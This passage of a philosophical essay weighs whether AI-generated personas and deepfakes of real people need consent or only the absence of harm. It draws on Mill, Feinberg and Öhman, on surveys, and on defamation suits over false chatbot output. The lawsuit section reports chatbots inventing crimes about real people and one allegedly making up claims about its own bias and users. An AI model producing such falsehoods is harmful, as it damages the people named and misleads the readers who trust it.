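One way to decide what "likely enough" means in the harm rule is to weigh the benefit of useful rehearsals against the harm from misuse. Here the misuse rate, *p*, is 1%. If a useful rehearsal is worth 1 unit and nasty messages do a victim 20 units of harm, the highest acceptable misuse rate is about 4.8%, so the rule allows the personas. If the harassment is stalking that does a victim 300 units of harm, the limit falls to about 0.33%, and the rule forbids them.

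| | Total benefit | Total harm | Harm rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rehearsal, nasty messages | 990 × 1 = 990 | 10 × 20 = 200 | allows | forbids |
| Useful rehearsal, stalking | 990 × 1 = 990 | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | forbids | forbids |
| Mild amusement, nasty messages | 990 × 0.1 = 99 | 10 × 20 = 200 | forbids | forbids |
| Useful rehearsal, stalking, with a safeguard that stops eight harassers and puts off 100 honest users | 890 × 1 = 890 | 2 × 300 = 600 | allows | forbids |

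The consent rule gives the same result in every row because nothing in the table changes whether the subjects agreed. If fifty of them had agreed, the rule would allow their personas and forbid the other 950.

The harm rule's answer also depends on what would have happened without the model. In the stalking case, suppose seven of the ten harassers would have done just as much damage without a persona. The model then adds only three victims and 900 units of harm, which is less than the benefit, so the rule allows the personas. This calculation relies on the counterfactual account and so shares its problem with duplicated acts.

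One could reasonably object to the whole calculation because the users get the benefits while the subjects suffer the harm, and it is not obvious that 990 slightly easier conversations can justify even one case of stalking. Someone who holds the harm rule can respond by refusing to let small conveniences outweigh severe harm at all. The stalking case would then fail the harm rule even with the safeguard, unless the remaining risk was extremely small. Anthropic asks its models to consider the probability and severity of harm, among other things, but no developer has real values for *b* and *h*.

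Mill discusses a similar problem with the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, it would be right to ban it, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes. He suggests that sellers keep a register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Requiring the subject's consent for every persona has much the same drawback. Asking for the user's purpose and recording it is closer to Mill's register.

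A low rate of misuse does not excuse a supplier from taking care. Citron and Solove describe a case in which the data broker Docusearch found Amy Boyer's work address and gave it to a client, who went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker must take reasonable care not to expose the people it investigates to unreasonable risk. Presumably very few of Docusearch's clients killed anyone, but the court thought stalking was a foreseeable use of the service.

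### The argument from liberty

The main argument for the harm rule is that the consent rule gives each person a veto over things other people do that do her no harm. The user who rehearses in private is trying to think something through. Mill puts freedom of thought first among the liberties that society must respect, and treats freedom of expression as almost inseparable from it. Stopping the user takes away some of that freedom, and the colleague gains nothing she would notice.

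This argument is stronger against a law than against a company's policy. A developer that refuses to offer personas punishes nobody, and the user can rehearse with a friend or use another model. But Mill treats bans on selling a product as restrictions on the buyer's liberty, and if every major developer refused, users would be almost as restricted as under a ban.

The liberty argument also needs a strong form of the harm principle. *Harm Principles* distinguishes views that make preventing harm a necessary condition for a restriction from weaker views that make it only part of a sufficient case. Only the strong form rules out restricting a harmless act. Someone who holds a weaker form can care a great deal about harm and still think that lack of consent is sometimes reason enough to forbid something. So the liberty argument puts the burden of justification on the consent rule's defenders,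 but it does not show that they can't meet it.

### Harm that nobody notices

Critics of the harm rule can point out that the subject may never find out what happened to her. Suppose a recruiter privately asks a model to imitate a job applicant, dislikes the answers, and rejects her. She never learns why, so she isn't upset and has no evidence to bring to anyone.

Feinberg argues convincingly that a person can be harmed without knowing it, because harm depends on whether events go against his interests. If someone spreads a libel about him among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country, it harms him even if he never hears of it, because he has a stake in his reputation as well as in his feelings. Feinberg applies the same reasoning to the dead, who can be harmed when an enemy forges evidence that they were adulterers or plagiarists. So the applicant has been harmed, and a fake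 interview could also harm a dead scholar. Finding the evidence is a separate problem. Record-keeping and outside audits can help, though they may miss an individual recruiter.

The reply does not cover the colleague's persona, because the rehearsal did not affect her job or reputation. In the nearest case in Feinberg's essay, a trespasser takes one unseen step inside a landowner's gate, which sets back the landowner's interest in exclusive possession. Feinberg includes this among interests whose rationality one can doubt. If the colleague has a similar interest in her persona, the rehearsal harms her slightly. Otherwise, it is at most a harmless wrong.

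Small harms are also difficult to judge because they can add up. Thousands of students might ask chatbots to imitate the same historian, and each imitation might get her views slightly wrong. No single conversation damages her career, but eventually many people believe she holds a view she has spent years arguing against. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, cites Feinberg's term for this, "accumulative harm", and gives the example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but many cars together can make the air unhealthy. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which enough people acting in a certain way produce a bad result, yet no one person's action seems to make a difference.

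One reply is that tiny effects still count. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice, so there can be harms that nobody perceives. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's arguments for this highly questionable. Another reply is that there may be a threshold at which one more conversation causes a large harm. If one conversation in a thousand convinces an editor to drop the historian, and losing the contract does her 1,000 units of harm, each conversation does an average of 1 unit. This reply works only if such thresholds exist, and nobody knows where they are.

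Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by testing policies instead of single conversations. Unlike a driver, who controls one car, a developer sets the rule for all of its model's imitations of the historian and can add up their effects. Citron and Solove note that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission already treats a small harm to many people as potentially substantial. They also warn that compensating millions of people for tiny losses could bankrupt a company without doing much for anyone.

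Harm is harder to add up when the imitations come from twenty developers, each of which contributes too little to matter on its own. The consent rule has an advantage here, because the historian can refuse permission without showing which conversation hurt her, but it loses that advantage when the harm is a general loss of trust in recordings. Even if every person depicted in a fake had agreed to it, the fakes together could still make people doubt genuine recordings, and no single person's consent would settle the matter.

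## Using someone without consent when no harm follows

The colleague has not agreed to the persona, but it does her no harm. The harm rule leaves out something important if a harmless act can still wrong someone. Otherwise, the consent rule stops people from doing things that nobody has good reason to complain about. Legal philosophers have argued about this for years using examples of trespass. More recently, philosophers have discussed sexual deepfakes that only their maker sees.

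### A nap in someone else's bed

A stranger enters a house while the owner is out, naps in her bed and leaves. He breaks nothing, and nobody ever finds out. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that wrongs of this kind should make liberals abandon Mill's principle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The stranger wrongs the owner.
2. He does not harm her, since she is no worse off than if he had stayed away.
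3. The state may nevertheless forbid what he did.
4. If the state may forbid only harmful acts, it may not forbid this one.
5. So the state may forbid some acts that are not harmful.

To explain why the stranger wrongs her, Ripstein quotes another line from Mill: "Over himself, over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign." On this view, there are some matters in which people answer only to themselves. The owner decides who sleeps in her house, and the stranger took that decision away from her, so he would have wronged her even if he had changed the sheets and repaired a tap.

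A defender of the harm principle could say that the nap does harm her, much as Feinberg says of the unseen trespasser. The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks that if people stretch the word "harm" in this way to cover whatever they already want to ban, the principle no longer helps them decide what to ban. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes a related criticism. Defenders of the harm principle often rely on personal sovereignty to settle where it applies, and critics respond that sovereignty alone would then be enough.

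Bird (2007), in *Harm versus sovereignty*, replied to Ripstein, who published a rejoinder the same year. *Harm Principles*, a later defence of the harm principle, accepts that the nap is a harmless wrong. It changes the test from whether a particular act did harm to whether banning acts of that kind would prevent harm. If one country banned all trespass and an otherwise identical country banned only harmful trespass, some people in the second would enter houses they thought were empty and find the owner at home. Nervous owners there would spend more on locks or enjoy their homes less. The total ban probably prevents harm, so this version of the harm principle permits it. Someone who holds this version can accept every step of Ripstein's argument, including the conclusion that the state may forbid some harmless acts, and still insist that a ban must prevent harm.

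The same defence applies to AI developers, who set rules for kinds of request. Suppose a developer allowed sexual deepfakes of real people as long as users kept them private. Some users would overestimate how secure their files were, and others would decide to share the images after a break-up. A developer who cared only about harm would therefore have good reason to refuse all such requests, including those that would have hurt nobody. So the two rules often lead to the same policy on sexual deepfakes, even if they give different verdicts on a particular image.

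Critics reply that this bans the nap for the wrong reason. The owner objects to what the stranger did in her bedroom, but the defence relies on what other trespassers might do elsewhere. The legal philosopher Hamish Stewart objects that a similar justification for outlawing rape "fails to take the individual victim seriously". This is a good objection if the defence is meant to explain why the act is wrong, but a weaker one if it is meant to explain what the state may punish. *Harm Principles* gives the example of people who trespass at night with no risk that the owner will detect them. If stopping them would prevent no harm but would probably hurt them and their families, it is far from obvious that the state should step in.

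In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Tadros (2011) finds gaps in both principles. The harm principle cannot explain why the state may stop people from interfering with someone's self-sacrifice, since the interference may leave that person better off. The sovereignty principle protects people from harm only when the harm interferes with their sovereignty, which is a poor basis for protecting those who lack the capacity for sovereignty, such as infants. Tadros concludes that a sound principle for criminal law must draw on both.

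### From bedrooms to faces

A harmless wrong can also be done to a person's body. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, cites the rape of an unconscious person who suffers no injury and never learns of it. Almost everyone regards this as a grave wrong. This example is stronger than the nap, and it is very hard to reconcile with the view that an act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off. But it does not show that imitating someone is also a harmless wrong.

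In both examples, the wrongdoer physically uses something that belongs to the victim. Suppose instead that the stranger never enters the house. He finds photographs from its last sale listing, builds an exact copy of the bedroom in his own garage, and naps there. The owner might find this unnerving, but it is much less clear that he has used anything of hers. A deepfake resembles the copied bedroom in this respect, because its maker neither touches the subject nor stops her using her own face. Anyone who thinks the deepfake wrongs her must explain why a copy of a person is different from a copy of a room.

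People care far more about their faces and bodies than about their bedrooms, which is one possible explanation. But they also care about what others privately think of them, and they have no right to control that.

### The pervert's dilemma

The scholar Carl Öhman built a puzzle from this comparison with private thought. In Öhman's example, which Kirkpatrick also uses, a user takes pictures that someone has posted of herself and makes a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman points out that three plausible claims then conflict:

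1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally permissible.
3. If the subject can never find out and nobody else can ever see the deepfake, it does not differ from a fantasy in any way that matters morally.

If the fantasy is permissible and the deepfake does not differ from it in any way that matters, the deepfake is permissible too. That contradicts the claim that making the deepfake is wrong. Öhman calls this "the pervert's dilemma", and resolving it requires giving up at least one of the claims.

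Few people want to condemn ordinary fantasies, so most of the argument is about whether deepfakes differ from them in a relevant way. The obvious differences do not work well as answers. Effort can't be the problem, because although making a deepfake used to take more effort than imagining something, an elaborate fantasy may take longer than typing a prompt. The risk of a leak can't be the problem either, because the example rules out leaks. The deepfake also exists outside the user's head, but so does a diary entry describing the fantasy, and few people think that writing one wrongs the person in it.

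Öhman answers that the difference between a deepfake and a fantasy appears only when we look beyond the individual image. Men make most pornographic deepfakes for other men, and the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects. New Statesman (2025) cites research that 98% of deepfakes are sexually explicit and that 99% of those depict women and girls. Fantasising is not a gendered practice in the same way. On this account, a deepfake considered in isolation is no worse than a fantasy, but the practice it belongs to is wrong.

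Öhman's answer explains why a deepfake of an actress might seem worse than one of a powerful male politician. But Kirkpatrick objects that a secret deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual man would also wrong him, so gender oppression cannot be the whole explanation. Öhman's answer also fits the consent rule less well than a harm rule that counts harm to groups. If the problem is that such images help to degrade women, one woman's permission does not remove it, because other women still bear the effects.

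### Fakes that nobody sees

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three ways deepfakes hurt the people in them, and two of these require somebody to see the fake. One is illocutionary harm, the pressure to respond publicly to a fake. The actress Portia de Rossi avoided discussing her sexuality for several years after a tabloid published genuine photographs of her with a girlfriend. If someone had released a fake video of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm or deny it. The fake would have harmed her as a speaker even though the claim was true.

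The second is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone uses a stream of slightly altered recordings of a person to make her doubt her own memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people watched doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Participants were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. The person recorded is also the intended viewer, so this harm cannot occur if she never sees the recordings.

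That leaves what Rini and Cohen call "virtual domination", in which deepfakes turn real people into "digital toys" with no will of their own. On the forums where pornographic deepfakes began, users casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular scenes. The idea could apply even to an image that nobody else sees, and it describes well what many people find repellent about such an image. But someone can also treat a woman as a toy in his imagination. If that attitude is what makes the deepfake wrong, some fantasies are wrong for the same reason, and we still haven't explained how the two differ.

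Story and Jenkins, two philosophers whom Kirkpatrick discusses, focus on representations that deliberately show something that did not happen. They argue that distributing one without the subject's consent always wrongs her, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong, because it tampers with her social identity. People have an interest in shaping their own relationships, and a convincing fake interferes with them. An image that nobody sees does not change how anyone treats her, so Story and Jenkins conclude that it is "not obvious" that someone who makes one purely for himself "does anything inherently wrong". They therefore resolve the dilemma by doubting that making the deepfake is always wrong.

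By the same reasoning, the user in the running example would tamper with the colleague's social identity by posting the rehearsal as the colleague's own words, but not by keeping it private.

### Who may use a face

Kirkpatrick thinks that even the secret deepfake wrongs its subject, and tries to explain why without appealing to harm. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. People have an interest in their health or reputation whether or not anyone has a duty to respect it. They also have an interest in authority, the power to decide what others may do to them or with what is theirs. If someone secretly photographs a friend after promising not to, the friend's health and reputation do not suffer, but the photographer has overridden a decision that was the friend's to make.

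On this account, people have authority over their "biometric identity", which includes the face and voice, and using software to generate new performances from it requires their permission. An analogy with a forged cheque supports the claim. A debtor owes £50 and intends to pay, but before he does, his creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself exactly £50. The creditor has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged the debtor by acting as the author of the debtor's payment. Kirkpatrick adds that forging the cheque is wrong even if the creditor dies before cashing it.

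The cheque shows that accuracy does not excuse a forgery. The example is less helpful for a deepfake that nobody but the user will see, because a cheque is meant to be presented to a bank. Suppose the creditor copies the debtor's signature on scrap paper and then burns it. He has made something that looks like an act of the debtor's, but he hasn't acted in the debtor's name, and it is doubtful that he has wronged anyone. A secret deepfake could resemble either the forged cheque or the scrap paper. Kirkpatrick defends the interest in authority as an interest in being the sole author of the actions attributed to us, but in the secret case nobody attributes the actions to the subject, since even the user knows they never happened.

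Kirkpatrick allows artists to depict people without permission because a drawing interprets its subject, while a deepfake uses her features as raw material. Yet a skilled artist could study the photographs used for a deepfake and draw an equally explicit and realistic picture. It would be strange if the software user had seriously wronged her and the artist had not wronged her at all. If both have wronged her, the objection is to sexual depiction without consent, and the technology matters much less. Claire Benn's position may be easier to defend. According to Stone, in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn argues that using anyone's likeness in pornography requires permission, even if AI generated the image.

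Even if Kirkpatrick's argument succeeds, it hardly applies to the former colleague, because her persona is text and uses neither her face nor her voice. The argument is hard to extend to her turns of phrase, since people pick up one another's phrases all the time and nobody has authority over that.

### What each answer costs

The first of three responses to the secret deepfake is that it is harmful after all, because the subject has lost control over her image. Baroness Charlotte Owen, who campaigned for a British ban on making pornographic deepfakes, said that women have "lost the ability to choose who owns sexually explicit images of them", as New Statesman reported. This response lets someone keep the harm rule and still condemn the image. But people lose control of how others depict them whenever someone draws them, gossips about them or reviews their work. To exclude those cases, we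 have to say which kinds of control people are entitled to. The entitlement then explains why the deepfake is wrong, and calling its violation a harm adds very little.

Another response is to accept that the deepfake is a harmless wrong. This takes the complaint as the subject states it, but makes the limits of the wrong harder to identify. People can at least try to estimate degrees of harm, such as lost wages or months of distress, but without harm it is difficult to say how bad a wrong is or whether it outweighs what the requester gains. Young, for instance, thinks that a single private simulation may infringe someone's authority only weakly. Calling an act wrong also does not settle whether a company should refuse to help with it, let alone whether a court should punish it. For example, most people would agree that secretly breaking a promise is wrong, but hardly anyone thinks the police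 should intervene.

The last option is to deny that the secret deepfake wrongs anyone. People who take this view can still favour a ban on making such images, because in practice files leak. Successive British governments have promised to legislate against producing them. But the view is harder to accept if the woman finds out. Suppose the user dies, and his sister finds the images on his laptop, deletes them and tells the woman. She would probably be horrified, and most people would think her horror was justified. With the user dead and the files gone, it is hard to see what would justify it if making the images did not wrong her. It seems more natural to say that she has discovered a wrong he had already done to her.

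This argument does not show whether the wrong was also a harm, because people who count loss of control as harm can say that she discovered a harm too. A sceptic can also answer that people are often horrified to learn about others' fantasies, even though those fantasies wrong nobody. But the argument gives some reason to reject the third response for sexual images.

It gives much less reason to condemn the rehearsal. If the colleague found the transcript, she might be annoyed, or touched that the user had taken so much trouble over the conversation. Her reaction would depend on what the persona said, and she would have more to resent if the user had made it beg for forgiveness for an hour than if it had discussed a missed deadline. This suggests that lack of consent matters more for some uses of a person than for others. Someone can therefore accept that some harmless acts are wrong, and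 require consent for sexual images, without requiring it for every imitation.

### What people think

Arguments about the secret deepfake rely heavily on intuition. Öhman claims that most people would think the user does something wrong, and Kirkpatrick acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" with readers who see the deepfake as an extension of fantasy. Surveys can at least show how common each intuition is.

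In a survey experiment published in 2021, Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace tested attitudes to deepfakes among a representative sample of American adults. Respondents considered non-consensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful, and a large majority wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling a pornographic video as fictional did not make it seem less wrong, although labels made other deepfakes seem considerably less so.

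The difference makes sense if people object to the two kinds of video for different reasons. Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, worry that a realistic fake can falsify the record of how someone has behaved, for example by showing Taylor Swift advertising rifles. A clear label mostly solves that problem, because viewers then know she didn't do it. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, notes that a growing body of research attributes the main harm of pornographic deepfakes to making and circulating the images without consent, rather than to deceiving viewers. So a developer cannot make a pornographic deepfake acceptable to most people by adding a watermark.

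In a 2024 study, Brigham and colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, including sexual ones. The scenarios differed in who made the deepfake, why, and what happened to it. Respondents strongly opposed making the deepfakes without consent and opposed sharing them even more, especially when they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for them. These answers fit a mixed view, on which making a deepfake without consent is already wrong and sharing it is worse.

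Neither result settles Öhman's dilemma. Respondents who read that someone made a deepfake and kept it private may still think it could leak, and might disapprove because of that risk. People who call an image "harmful" may mean only that it is wrong. Researchers could test this better by telling some respondents about a fantasy, others about a drawing and others about a deepfake, and assuring them all that nobody else will ever see or hear of it. They would ask separately whether the subject was wronged and whether she was worse off, and check whether respondents believed the assurance of secrecy. Even a clear majority could be mistaken, as majorities have been about many harmless sexual acts.

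The responses to both surveys are strong evidence against defending a tool for making private sexual images on the grounds that most subjects would not mind. They provide no such evidence about how people would react to a text persona of themselves made to rehearse a difficult conversation.

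## When consent is not needed, and when it is not enough

The consent rule forbids acts that most people think are permissible, including some that are part of a journalist's job. It would also stop a model from helping with them. Journalists do not ask a minister's permission before reporting that she took a bribe. Critics pan novels, cartoonists mock presidents, and biographers write about people who would rather they didn't. A daughter may publish a memoir that names her father and describes his drinking.

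### The veto objection

The main objection to the rule is that it lets people veto criticism of themselves, and those who have behaved badly have the most reason to do so. Suppose a street has ten landlords, three of whom ignore repairs, and tenants use a model to write an honest review of each. If landlords have to approve their reviews, the seven good landlords agree and the three bad ones refuse. Someone looking for a flat then finds only the seven favourable reviews and gets the wrong idea of the street, even though every review is accurate. A suspicious reader might wonder about the other three landlords, but couldn't tell whether they had refused or their tenants had never written reviews.

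The minister and the tenant formally have the same veto, but enforcing it takes lawyers and someone to watch for violations, and the minister is more likely to have both.

A rule limited to imitations can still suppress real evidence, because somebody has to tell imitations from genuine recordings. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies rights over people's names and likenesses, explains the problem in Popp's interview *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* If platforms must remove unauthorised replicas on request, a politician who dislikes a genuine recording can call it a fake, and so can a police officer filmed by a bystander. Platforms find it easier to take a video down than to investigate.

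Satire is also difficult for a consent rule because it often imitates real people. A comedian who writes a ridiculous speech for a president borrows his manner and attributes words to him that he never said. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, would allow some unauthorised deepfakes, particularly those that deceive nobody and comment on politics or tell a story about historical events. But that exception depends on what audiences believe, not on whether the president agreed.

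### An exception for public figures

The usual fix is to exempt public figures from the consent rule. Anyone may then write about people who sought office or fame, but everyone else can still refuse to be written about. The reasoning is that public figures accepted scrutiny when they entered public life and can easily answer back.

This exception does not cover several of the cases that prompted it, because the landlord, the memoirist's father and most police officers are not public figures.

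It also works badly for people who become newsworthy against their will. For example, a nurse might survive a train crash, pull two passengers from the wreckage, and be named on every news site by evening. She did not seek attention and has no press office, so neither reason for the exception applies to her. If she still counts as private, she can veto any account of the crash that mentions her, including one by a passenger she rescued. If she counts as public because reporters wrote about her, the press can remove anyone's veto by covering them.

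Exempting topics works better than exempting people. Writers could then describe what the nurse did at the crash without asking her, but would need her agreement to write about her divorce, now or in ten years. The tenant could discuss the landlord's repairs without his consent, but not his medical history. But it is hard to decide which topics qualify without asking questions about harm, such as how much readers need the information and how badly it would hurt the person.

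Even this exception does not cover the memoir, since an obscure man's drinking is not a matter of public concern. The daughter may write about it because it was part of her childhood too.

American law on likenesses depends on how someone uses a person's identity. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, draws on the legal scholar Michael Madow, who distinguishes three ways fame makes money: information about celebrities' lives, merchandise and advertising. The law tends to let anyone use the information and to give celebrities control over merchandise and advertising. Nike's lifetime deal with the basketball player LeBron James is worth about a billion dollars, yet it does not let Nike stop the sports network ESPN from running articles about him. This distinction would help a developer whose users want articles or advertisements,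 but it is less useful for the colleague's persona, which is neither.

### How defamation law works

Defamation law does not require writers to get permission, but it makes them liable afterwards for certain false statements. In Delaware, a plaintiff must show that a statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and caused injury (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The statement must also be false, and the publisher must have been at fault.

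The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. A private person can often win by showing that the publisher was careless about the truth. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite.

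States also differ on whether damage must be proved. Delaware presumes it for some kinds of accusation. Tennessee requires proof, but accepts evidence of humiliation or emotional distress in place of lost money.

Defamation law treats public figures differently only in that it excuses more mistakes about them. Whether or not the nurse is a public figure, she cannot use it to stop an accurate report of the crash.

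### Lawsuits over false AI output

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that an American gun-rights group had filed. ChatGPT's answer included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl sat on the group's board and had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was made up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

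Walters sued, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ABA Journal reports that she found neither negligence nor actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters had never asked OpenAI to correct the output and admitted that it did him no damage. The harm rule is consistent with this result, at least in hindsight. The consent rule would have been little use, because Riehl had not asked about Walters and nobody knew to seek his permission before the model mentioned him.

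Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of damage. It alleges in its complaint that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers. The summaries cited several sources, none of which said so. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

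The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company has apparently lost real money and is apparently not a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. Wolf River is a company, but a self-employed electrician could lose contracts in the same way.

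Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025. He said its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The chatbot had also allegedly recommended that he lose custody of his children, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on preventing bias in its AI, as Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Because they settled, no court ruled on the claim.

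Starbuck then sued Google over 22 outputs, including false accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. For now, both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Part of his evidence comes from the chatbot, which allegedly told him that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberately engineered bias against people like him. Adams held only that she could not rule this evidence out before the parties had exchanged evidence, and she did not find it reliable. A chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent figures about its users, so Starbuck will probably need Google's records.

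His letters look more useful. He says he wrote to Google about its AI's false statements on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs came after that. Before a company receives such a letter, a false output may be an innocent mistake. If the company understands the problem, could fix it and does nothing, it starts to look reckless. The fault requirement can therefore work like an opt-out rule that covers only falsehoods.

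Courts disagree about whether warnings to users excuse a company. Warnings helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters, but in June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked companies to fraud. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that the court rejected the argument that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a similar answer appeared after the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning. Google said it would appeal.

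Differences in the facts explain some of the disagreement. ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the document he was asking about, whereas the Munich court found nothing in the overview to suggest it was unreliable. Under the harm rule, what readers believe should matter. If Wolf River's complaint is right, its customers believed what they read.

### True statements and labelled fiction

Four versions of the tenant's post about the landlord show that defamation law differs from both rules. In the first three, the landlord loses tenants because of the post.

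| The post | Consent rule | Harm rule, counting any loss | Defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of ignored repairs | forbids | forbids | allows, because it is true |
| An invented leak | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| A false report of a leak, which the tenant had checked carefully | forbids | forbids, looking back | usually allows, because the tenant was not at fault |
| An obvious satire in which he rents out a swamp | forbids | allows | allows |

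The accurate post is the hard case for a simple harm rule. It may cost the landlord more than the invented leak would, but he loses money only because people know more about what they would be renting. A harm rule that ignored this would protect bad landlords almost as much as the consent rule does. Feinberg avoids this problem by counting a loss as harm only if it is wrongful.

But publishing a true statement can still be wrong. If the tenant accurately reports that the landlord has HIV, the post could do him serious harm without helping anyone decide whether to rent from him. Defamation law would not protect him, because the statement is true, so he needs a separate protection for privacy. A developer applying a harm test should therefore consider whether readers have a legitimate use for a fact, as well as whether it is true.

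Clearly labelled fiction is different because readers know it is invented, so they don't avoid a real landlord because of what happens in a story about him. This only works if readers see the label and believe it. If a novel's landlord has the same name, street and moustache as a real one, neighbours will still wonder which parts happened, even if the book carries a disclaimer. A label can also disappear when someone reposts a clip.

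Some fiction, such as pornographic deepfakes labelled as fake, hurts people without deceiving anyone. Rothman notes that an unauthorised deepfake can humiliate the person in it even when viewers know it is fake.

### Approved replicas that mislead

An act can also be unacceptable even with consent. Rothman sorts deepfakes of real people by whether the person authorised them and whether they deceive the public. Many are authorised and deceive nobody, and Rothman would allow these. For example, the rapper Eminem danced with a younger digital version of himself in a music video, and the film *Here* used AI to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger.

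An authorised replica can still mislead its audience. Suppose a financial adviser lets his firm clone his voice and use it to phone 400 clients, who think he has looked at their savings himself. He has agreed, so the consent rule allows the calls, but the harm rule forbids them if the clients are likely enough to lose money by trusting the advice. If the advice is good and nobody loses anything, the harm rule, read strictly, allows the calls too. Yet the clients could reasonably feel wronged by the firm, much as the owner of the borrowed bed might.

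Rothman thinks the law should address such deception whether or not the person depicted agreed to it. Convincing fakes can sway elections, mislead shoppers and make recordings less useful as evidence in court. But most American laws on the use of people's likenesses allow deceptive replicas if the rights holder has authorised them. The remedy for the adviser's clients is fairly simple, since the clone can say at the start of the call that it is a clone.

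Some losses to other people are not a reason to forbid an authorised replica. A young actor may miss a part because a studio made Tom Hanks look younger instead of casting someone new. Rothman regards this as ordinary competition, like the loss of acting jobs when broadcasters turned to reality shows. That seems right, but a harm rule is consistent with it only if the rule is limited to wrongful losses, since a rule that counted any loss would count the young actor's.

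### When one person's story exposes another

A woman asks a model to help her write publicly about having the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. She has thought about it carefully and wants her name on the article. Her identical twin has chosen not to take the test and has told nobody about her own risk. Anyone who knows the twins and reads the article will learn that the twin almost certainly has the gene too.

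If the writer's consent is enough, the consent rule doesn't account for the twin. A defender of the rule can answer that the article also involves the twin, so the model needs both sisters' agreement. But then the twin can forbid her sister to write about her own illness, and the veto objection applies again. The same choice arises for the memoir and nearly any archive of personal messages.

The harm rule at least lets a model weigh both sisters' interests. The twin might lose a job or a relationship, or learn something she had decided not to know. The writer has a strong interest in describing her own life, and other patients may benefit. A model could suggest leaving out the word "identical" or warning the twin first. If neither is possible, the rule gives no precise answer, because nobody can measure these interests on a common scale.

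Relatives can also suffer without any disclosure. Rothman mentions families who see a dead relative "reanimated" against their wishes. An actor might license his replica before he dies, for example, and his widow might then keep seeing it in insurance advertisements. His consent covers the use of his face, but it doesn't make the advertisements easier for her to watch. Still, few people would have let her veto his advertisements while he was alive, and it isn't obvious that she should gain that power when he dies. Her distress is a good reason to warn her, and perhaps to keep the advertisements off the channels she watches, but it is a weaker reason to cancel his contract.

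### Signing for a child

Rothman is particularly worried about young athletes, who can now earn money from their names and faces. Agents recruit some of them in middle school. Parents might give an agent permanent rights over a child's name, likeness and voice in exchange for what looks like a lot of money. The agreement may be legally sound even though the person being replicated never made it.

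Parents can validly consent to many things for their children, including surgery. But a child with appendicitis needs treatment now, while a decision about who will control her face at thirty can wait until she is eighteen. A film part falls between these cases, since she can only play a ten-year-old while she is about ten. This suggests letting parents approve particular uses during childhood, with the permission ending when the child grows up unless she chooses to renew it. The use of existing replicas would also have to stop when the permission ends, or the expiry date would have little effect.

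### Selling a likeness for good

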